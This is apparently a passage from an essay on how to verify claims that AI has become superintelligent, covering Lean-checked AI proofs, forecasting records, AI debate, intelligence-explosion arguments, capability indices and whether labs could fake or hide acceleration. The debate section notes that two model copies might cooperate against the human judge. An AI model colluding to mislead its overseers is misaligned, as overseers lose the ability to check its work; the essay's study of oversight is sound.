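This is a good way to rule out hidden people, as long as the task is new. If the inventor had seen it a year early, 25 million people working full time could have done it in advance. The size of the task matters too. Yampolskiy also suggests asking the AI to label and describe 100 billion images in two minutes, which is about 14 images for every person on Earth, at eight seconds per image. People could just about do that if a one-word label were enough, though nobody could organise it. He also says the inventor could let the AI design the tests, which would bring back the trapdoor problem.

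Yampolskiy then infers that only an AGI could pass. This depends on the task needing general intelligence. One of his examples is describing a random image in detail. It was reasonable in 2012 to guess that this needed general intelligence, but in 2025 GPT-5 could describe ordinary photographs and scored only 57 percent on the AGI Score. A company with enough chips could run many copies of such a model and pass the test without having an AGI.

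His formal definition helps explain what went wrong. A problem is AI-complete if people can solve it and any other AI problem can be converted into it. Describing images might qualify, because someone could photograph a page from any exam and ask for an explanation. But a random set of photographs would contain very few exam papers, so a system could describe nearly all of them well without being able to do the exams.

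Even if the task needed human-level intelligence, passing would be evidence of superhuman speed or numbers, not of what Bostrom calls quality superintelligence. Yampolskiy assumes that the inventor can speed up any AI by running it on faster hardware.

### Three theorems from 2026

Random checks also work poorly for mathematical proofs, because one false step can ruin a proof. If a proof has 17 million lines and one is wrong, someone who reads 1,000 random lines has a 1 in 17,000 chance of finding the mistake. For proofs like this, mathematicians use Lean, a programming language precise enough for a computer to check every step.

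The Riemann hypothesis is the most famous result checked this way. It says exactly where the zeta function, which is closely tied to how often prime numbers occur, can equal zero. Bernhard Riemann posed it in 1859, so nobody could have designed the question around a known answer. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with the company's model Claude.

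By Alpöge's account, people contributed a lot at the start and much less at the end. In his announcement, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says he wanted to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting, and guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. He writes that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he admitted to limited mastery of some of the mathematics. The work took about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

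Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks that each step follows from the basic rules of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that this differs from one AI checking another's work because the kernel is conventional software that follows fixed rules. The kernel could still contain a bug, but programmers have written versions in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them.

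The day after the announcement, the two groups that maintain Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they checked the statement as well as the proof. Two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's version of the hypothesis. People had written that version by 2025, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes. Techno-Science reports that the proof relied on no unproven assumptions and that Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

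Checking the statement matters because Lean can't check whether it matches what someone meant to prove. Suppose someone defines "zeta" as a function that is never zero. "Every zero of zeta is on the line" is then true because there are no zeros, and Lean will accept a proof of it. Something like this seems to have happened in 2025, when a post on the Lean community's forum, *MENTA v6*, announced a formal proof that a certain condition was equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. A reader quickly found a line in the code that marked the zeta function as a stub, or placeholder. Another post that spring, *Lean Formalization of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported a formalization that compiled fully, but that alone wouldn't show that it proved the right statement.

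Lean also changes which proofs people can check quickly. A rival draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, made the news on the day of Alpöge's announcement. It is over 900 pages long and unfinished, and mathematicians were still working through it days later, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Checkers needed only a day for Alpöge's much longer proof, which nobody yet fully understands. A mathematician's reputation is a poor substitute for either kind of check. AMS's *On Michael Atiyah and the Riemann Hypothesis* (2018) discusses a proposed proof by Atiyah, one of the most decorated mathematicians of the time, that other mathematicians did not accept.

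A polytope is a shape with flat sides in any number of dimensions. According to the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, the number of steps needed to walk along the edges between any two corners is at most a fixed polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026), Gil Kalai recalls inviting other mathematicians to work on the conjecture together online in 2010. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released a disproof by one of its models.

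The smallest polytope in the construction apparently has 10^(10^19) dimensions, Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, so nobody could check the disproof by drawing the shape and counting steps. Huiberts, who works on this kind of problem, hadn't looked at the proof but wrote, "I see they have a Lean certificate so I believe the claim." Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, reports that the certificate covers the disproof and the main bounds, but that OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it asked the model to do, how much computing time it used, or how much people steered the model.

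Some disproofs are much easier to check. In July 2026, Alpöge and Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem about when a certain kind of function can be reversed. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* says the counterexample fits in a single social media post. Checking it takes routine algebra, whereas several earlier "proofs" of the conjecture contained subtle errors.

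The division of work is better documented for the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2008. It implies that on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't solve a problem with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary one. The startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof on November 6, 2026. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026) reports that David Turturean built the company's research system, gave it the problem and checked the results. The system, which ran an Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day.

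Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reports that AI models also wrote the formal statements, the first draft of the paper and the Lean code. Lean accepted the four final theorems without gaps or added assumptions, and two separate versions of the checker agreed. According to the company's own notes, a person still has to confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the published conjecture, no machine checked the paper itself, and one theorem depends on an earlier result that nobody has formalized in Lean. UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* reports that Aaronson considers the proof correct but doesn't fully understand it.

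### What a checked proof leaves open

If the Lean statement means what people think it means, a proof that passes Lean's check shows that the theorem is true. This holds even if the prover is far more intelligent than the people checking its work and none of them can follow the argument. It also holds if the prover is dishonest, because the validity of each step doesn't depend on the prover's motives.

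The proof doesn't show who found it, because Lean would accept the same proof if a hidden team of people had written it. We rely mostly on Alpöge's own account of how he and Claude divided the work. He used an internal version of Claude, so outsiders can't test his account by repeating the work with the same model. Outsiders have even less evidence about who found the Hirsch result.

A large number of results is better evidence that an AI produced them than any single result is. In October 2026, OpenAI released 706 significant mathematical results at once, according to Understanding AI. If each would have taken one mathematician a year, a company faking them with hidden people would have needed 706 person-years of secret expert work. The SuperCAPTCHA relies on the same reasoning, which is stronger here because the problems were harder.

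A proof is also weak evidence of ability outside mathematics. Understanding AI suggests that a model might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Mathematics may be unusually easy to train for, because a computer can check millions of attempts and reward the good ones. Wei expects AI to solve every task that is possible and easy to check, which would leave it better at those tasks than at others.

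Even within mathematics, one success doesn't show how often a model succeeds. Anthropic has described an earlier attempt in which Claude couldn't resolve the Riemann hypothesis but found another new result. Companies choose which successes to announce, and usually don't publish a list of the problems their models failed to solve. One result may also need less insight than its fame suggests. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg said the Jacobian counterexample "tells us essentially nothing", since a machine can check far more formulas than a person can (quoted in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*).

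### Problems that somebody had already solved

A proof can also be correct without being new. In October 2025, OpenAI executive Kevin Weil posted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as "open", explained that the label meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved them, and Weil deleted his post.

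All of those solutions could have been correct, and checking them in Lean would not have exposed the mistake. To find it, people needed to search the literature, as GPT-5 had done. Finding an obscure paper is useful and sometimes difficult, but it is a different ability from solving the problem. The mistake seems to have been honest, and the word "open" made it easy to make.

A case a few weeks later was less clear. Harmonic announced that its system Aristotle had proved Erdős problem 124 on its own and checked the proof in Lean. 科學人's *AI首次獨立破解30年數學懸案* (2025) reports that Bloom was impressed by the automatic formal proof, but thought the solution was short and fairly easy, and might have been in the training data. The system had solved a weaker version of the problem.

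An OpenAI model's May 2026 disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture is much harder to explain away. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points on a sheet of paper can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports that nine outside mathematicians checked and shortened the proof. Bloom had put the problem on his list of the ten best Erdős problems only a month earlier, because it had resisted experts for decades. Those experts would very likely have known about an existing solution, so a problem's fame is some protection against mistaking an old solution for a new one.

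### Abilities that resist checking

Many of the abilities people would want from a superintelligence have no automatic checker like Lean. Wei gives the example of a new diet. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether this makes people healthier would take years. Political and business strategy is even harder to check, because nobody can run the same war or launch the same company twice. If a government follows an AI's advice and the economy grows, it might have grown anyway.

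A further problem with verifying good judgement is that people may disagree about which outcome is good. Two doctors can agree on everything that will happen to an elderly patient with and without an operation and still disagree about whether to operate.

A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, even though forecasting looks easier to check because people can wait and see. According to Understanding AI, superforecasters, who have excellent records on earlier questions, had given a 10 percent chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium problem in mathematics by the end of 2026. The Riemann proof doesn't show that they were wrong, because events with a 10 percent chance should happen one time in ten. It counts more heavily against Claude, which gave a 0.05 percent chance of a proof within a 40-day window, according to thezvi.

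A lucky guess can look like great foresight. In July 2026, someone posting as Myk predicted that the hypothesis would fall on November 21, which turned out to be the day of the certification. The same post predicted that Gödel's theorem, which has a valid proof, would fall in February 2027, so the correct date is not good evidence that Myk could see the future.

Forecasters can also fake a record on purpose. An old investment scam starts with 1,024 strangers. The swindler tells half of them that a share will rise this week and the other half that it will fall, then repeats this each week with only those who got the correct forecast. After ten weeks, one person has seen ten correct forecasts and may be ready to hand over money. An AI company could do the same by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best one's record. To prevent this, a verifier should choose the questions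 and collect every forecast before the outcomes are known.

Even an honest forecasting record can take a long time to build. Suppose an AI gets 70 percent of yes-or-no questions right and the best people get 65 percent. Testers would need to give each side about 1,400 independent questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. This is feasible for questions about next month. Questions about the next 20 years would take 20 years to score, and they wouldn't be independent, because a single war could change hundreds of the answers. A good record on next month's questions is only weak evidence of skill at long-range forecasting.

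Debate might help when nobody can wait. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person judges. The judge doesn't need to be capable of producing either argument. If one system writes a 1,000-page railway plan with a serious mistake on page 612, a judge who reads ten random pages will probably miss it. The opposing system has an incentive to point out the mistake, and the judge can then check that page.

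Debate works only if the opponent is good enough to find the mistake and has a reason to reveal it. Two copies of the same model may miss the same mistakes or cooperate against the judge. The judge may also prefer the more persuasive speaker to the more accurate one. Even a fair debate helps only when the disagreement can be reduced to something the judge can check. If the two systems give the same estimate of the railway's costs but different forecasts of how many people will want to use it in 2050, the judge may have no good way to choose between them.

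## Could a runaway acceleration of progress be faked?

A singularity is a process, so no single proof or test score could show that one has begun. Anyone claiming that one had begun would need to show that progress was speeding up and that AI was the cause. Both claims are harder to check than a theorem, because the evidence is mostly curves, growth rates and companies' accounts of their own work.

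### The intelligence-explosion argument

Chalmers's 2010 version of Good's argument goes roughly like this:

1. People will build an AI about as intelligent as themselves.
2. They will probably do it by a method they can improve, so a more intelligent AI will follow.
3. That AI will be better than people at designing AI, so it can design a successor that people couldn't.
4. Each increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis.
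5. Unless something stops the process, a series of such steps leads to superintelligence, and leads there soon if each step is quick.

The conclusion depends heavily on the proportionality thesis. Suppose an AI with an intelligence of 1 designs a successor that is 10 percent more intelligent. The table shows what happens if later gains stay the same, grow or shrink.

| Later gains | Intelligence after 3 generations | Generations needed to reach 100 |
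|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 1.33 | 49 |
| Each a tenth larger than the last | 1.37 | 20 |
| Each a tenth smaller than the last | 1.30 | Never; it levels off at about 2.65 |

Chalmers supports the thesis by suggesting that the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this example comes from a single moment very early in the history of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, so it can't show that gains would continue over dozens of generations. Thorstad adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems, so design ability doesn't simply rise with intelligence.

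Thorstad also gives general reasons to expect the gains to shrink. Good ideas get harder to find because people find the easy ones first. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold, and chips kept improving only because the industry put far more people and money into them. Bottlenecks also slow progress. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the last tenth, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Energy, factories and the size of atoms set further limits. Finally, exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains on measures such as chess ratings. Thorstad thinks that predicting a long period of explosive growth is an extraordinary claim, and that its defenders haven't produced the extraordinary evidence it needs.

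The point about chess is the weakest. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a player with a 400-point lead has an expected score about ten times the opponent's, and a player with an 800-point lead about a hundred times. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad also invited defenders to name a measure of ability that grows exponentially, and METR's time horizon now looks like one. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), it rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a 1,440-fold increase. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours, but even 5 hours would be a 600-fold increase. However, the measure covers mainly software tasks.

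The objections about ideas and bottlenecks are stronger, but they limit an explosion more than they rule one out. A process that became only ten times faster would still fit a decade of progress into a year. Harder ideas slow progress only if research effort doesn't grow fast enough to make up for them. An eighteenfold fall over 43 years means that chip research needed about 7 percent more effort each year for the same result. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, higher spending and better algorithms together multiply the effective computing power available for AI by about ten a year. AI ideas may be getting harder to find much faster than chip ideas did, but growth that fast could still make up for it.

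Thorstad can answer that even mildly diminishing returns add up over many cycles. Genewein and colleagues agree that sustained explosive growth is a strong assumption, and that in finite systems such growth usually flattens into an S-curve. They say nobody knows at what point AI research would flatten. The evidence on physical limits is also mixed. Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, reports that Hassabis said a shortage of memory chips was slowing progress. Google DeepMind commissioned a study from the research group Epoch AI, which found that the potential bottlenecks to scaling until 2030 could probably be overcome.

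### Why early data can't identify a singularity

In exponential growth, a quantity x grows at a constant percentage rate. In hyperbolic growth, the rate rises with the quantity itself. With a starting value of 1 and an initial rate of 0.1 a year, the equations are:

- Exponential: dx/dt = 0.1x, so x = e^(0.1t)
- Hyperbolic: dx/dt = 0.1x², so x = 1/(1 − 0.1t)

Bostrom's version of the intelligence explosion is hyperbolic. In *Superintelligence*, he calculates a system's rate of improvement by dividing the design effort applied to it by how hard it is to improve. If a smarter system supplies more effort and also finds each further improvement easier, intelligence enters the equation twice, which gives the x². Bostrom supports the second assumption with Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip capacity, which he attributes to roughly constant effort. Thorstad points out that the effort had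 risen enormously.

The last column below is an S-curve that starts like the exponential but has a ceiling of 100.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.105 | 1.111 | 1.104 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2.0 | 1.64 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 | 2.42 |
| 10 | 2.72 | Infinite | 2.67 |
| 50 | 148 | | 60 |

After one year the exponential and hyperbolic values differ by about half a percent, and few measurements of AI are that precise. Waiting five years helps less than the table suggests, because nobody knows the growth rate in advance. An analyst who saw the hyperbolic data could fit an exponential with a rate of about 13.9 percent, which would also go from 1 to 2 in five years and never be more than about 6 percent off in that time. The mistake would be obvious by year nine, when the fitted curve would be at 3.5 and the real one at 10, but by then only a year would be left before the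 singularity.

The opposite mistake has already happened with world population. As Thorstad recounts, a well-known model from 1960, based on a hyperbola fitted to population growth, predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026. There are now a little over eight billion people, and growth has slowed. The growth up to 1960 was real, but extending the curve produced a false singularity.

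A company could also get a hyperbolic curve just by changing the units. Suppose a model's accuracy on a test rises in a straight line, from zero by ten percentage points a year, but the company reports the average number of answers per mistake. That number is 1.11 after one year, 2 after five, 10 after nine and infinite after ten, when the model makes no mistakes. These are the hyperbolic figures in the table. Nothing in the report would be false, and since intelligence has no agreed unit, it would be hard to say that the company had chosen the wrong one.

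### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known public curve of AI progress is probably the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI sets the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It finds that since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, the best score has risen in a straight line by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

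*The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, reported a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, above the earlier trend. Claude Fable 5 had scored about 162.5 in June, so the best score rose by 11.5 points in five months, twice the usual pace. But the June score has a margin of error of about three points, and someone who wants to show acceleration can choose favorable dates. From o1-mini in September 2024 to Fable 5.2, the average gain is about 17 points a year.

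Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight kinds of curve, including a hyperbola, on four measures of ability. Epoch fitted each curve to the earlier data and checked how well it predicted the later data. Three of the four measures showed clear acceleration. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit best overall. But several upward-bending curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch couldn't determine a growth rate.

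This acceleration looks more like the result of a new method than of a feedback loop. People worked out how to train reasoning models, and progress sped up, as it might after any good invention. The three measures that accelerated also concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers have focused their training. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration, though it had less early data.

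Different indices can give different results even when everyone is honest. Anthropic's internal index showed a speed-up this spring that Epoch's did not. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's includes more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch's depends more on mathematics at the top end. A company that wanted to announce or deny a singularity could cite whichever index supported its claim.

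### Tests for an economic singularity

If AI were rapidly improving itself and doing more and more of the world's work, the effects should eventually appear in the economy. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed six signs to look for:

- Capital, such as machines and software, can easily replace labour.
- Productivity growth speeds up.
- A growing share of income goes to the owners of capital.
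- The stock of capital grows faster than output.
- Information technology makes up a growing share of capital.
- More productivity growth escapes the official statistics.

The Nobel-winning economist Nordhaus concluded that "the economic singularity is not near". Productivity growth, for example, was slowing, when it should have been rising if a singularity were approaching. According to a forum summary, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, he concluded that it would not happen before 2100.

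Stanford Digital Economy Lab now publishes an updated version as a monthly tracker, *Tracking the economic singularity*. It keeps three of the six signs and adds others, such as interest rates and electricity generation. It drops the capital-to-output ratio because a real takeoff could raise or lower it, and the other two because they are hard to measure. As of July 1, 2026, six of the twelve indicators were neutral, four gave mild evidence of a transformation and two gave strong evidence. The lab saw no decisive evidence overall.

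The two "strong" results are weaker than the label suggests. The lab compares each indicator with its 2010 level, as if any earlier trend had stopped there, so a share that has kept rising since before modern AI counts as evidence. Both strong indicators, the capital share and the share of software and research in fixed assets, continue such trends. Growth in output and productivity, which a singularity should raise most directly, showed no break from the past.

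The economist Jason Furman reached a similar view in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026). He estimates that building data centres has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent including the accompanying stock market boom. The effect is small relative to the spending because most of the money goes on imports. Alphabet alone expects to spend about $205 billion this year on AI infrastructure and related projects, according to *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026).

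A company couldn't easily fake 0.3 percent of American GDP, which is roughly $90 billion. But GDP includes the cost of building a data centre whether or not the computers inside do anything useful, so a speculative bubble could produce the same figure. Productivity would be better evidence, but Furman calls the signs of gains "debatable and not large". Economic figures also arrive late, so they are little help in judging whether research sped up last summer, though they can count against a claim that AI has already transformed the economy.

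### How fast the companies say they are going

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

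A month later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build better AI) was driving the recent jump in its models' abilities. The two statements may be compatible. Newer models, including Gemini 4 Neon, had come out in the meantime. AI could also be helping researchers a great deal while their problems get harder, so that overall progress stays steady. But the October report is better evidence, at least for the period it covers, because it rested on measurements. Kavukcuoglu offered none in November, and unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) notes that he gave no figure for the size of the effect.

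Anthropic gave METR, an outside group, access to its internal data and staff for about 11 weeks. On November 5, METR reported that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Taken literally, that means Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution.

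This is the best public evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, but it does not yet amount to an explosion. Progress could double in speed once and then stop accelerating. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, and that its 80 percent figure is very uncertain. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, people remained in control of the research and used AI mainly as an assistant.

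Employees gave much higher figures, with those using the strongest internal model saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because a person's speed isn't the company's speed. If AI made half of the work 12 times faster and didn't change the other half, the whole job would be only about 1.8 times faster. Redwood Research had already doubted an earlier figure of four times in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, at least if the figure meant that AI helped as much as having everyone do all their work four times as fast.

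Anthropic has also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this would mean researchers were more than twice as productive, if each line was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. The assumption about quality and concision matters because an AI that writes 800 lines where a person would write 100 also increases the amount of code eightfold.

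OpenAI's curve shows how a real acceleration can have ordinary causes. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the company's pretraining loss, a measure of how well its models predict text, improved much faster in 2026. OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data.

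### Which evidence is hardest to counterfeit

| Evidence | How someone could inflate it | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Capability index | Train models for its benchmarks, or choose convenient dates | Anyone can retest released models |
| Chips and data centres | Announce orders as if they were deliveries | Sales records, buildings and power use |
| GDP | Spend heavily on construction | National statistics |
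| Amount of code | Write longer programs | Very little |
| Employees' estimates | Ask enthusiasts just after a new model arrives | Very little |
| Internal progress curve | Change the test data or the scale | Whatever the company shows them |

Physical infrastructure is the hardest evidence to fake, but it is also the least informative about what is causing progress. Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre operating in September, had an estimated 946 megawatts of computing equipment, enough power for very roughly 800,000 American homes. Nobody could fake a facility that size with false records alone, but an inspector standing outside couldn't tell whether the chips were designing a better AI, answering customers' questions or running at half capacity.

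Chip sales don't currently suggest a runaway process either. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is very fast, but slower than the roughly sixfold growth in 2023. The capacity to run AI agents grew faster, 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips, but Epoch expects this growth to slow too.

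But slower growth in hardware doesn't rule out an explosion in software. In his December reply to OpenAI, Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in models' abilities in recent years. IT之家 reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and Kaplan says public estimates have usually been too high. If he is right, outsiders who judged Anthropic's progress by its hardware were looking at the less important cause and usually overestimated it.

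### Could a real acceleration stay hidden?

Progress has already accelerated to some extent. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that, based on the public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. That is much harder to argue given the unreleased models in METR's report, three of which Anthropic finished training between July and October.

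The faster progress becomes, the more a company can hide by briefly delaying a release. At twice the old speed, a company that keeps its best model private for six months is a year of ordinary progress ahead of what the public can see. At ten times the old speed, it would be five years ahead.

Hiding an intelligence explosion for long would probably be difficult. Thousands of employees would have to keep quiet, and a company that used its secret system to make money, discoveries or new chips would leave evidence. An explosion confined to software, on computers the company already owned, would be the easiest to hide. A researcher who saw only the electricity bill might notice nothing unusual, because the same machines would be running for the same number of hours.

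Outsiders therefore depend on what the laboratories let them see. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call the degree to which AI speeds up AI research the most relevant warning sign of rapid gains. They think the laboratories are best placed to track it, and that guesses from indirect signs would be far less reliable. But outsiders also need to check the laboratories' reassurances. In February, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support this argument. METR said the case relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see, including Anthropic's own monitoring for acceleration.

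Even after METR's November investigation, the public has to take a good deal on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up could help others go faster, which would make the risks worse. That is a sensible reason for secrecy if the acceleration is real, but a company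 faking its acceleration could give the same reason, and only someone who had seen the unredacted evidence could tell the difference.
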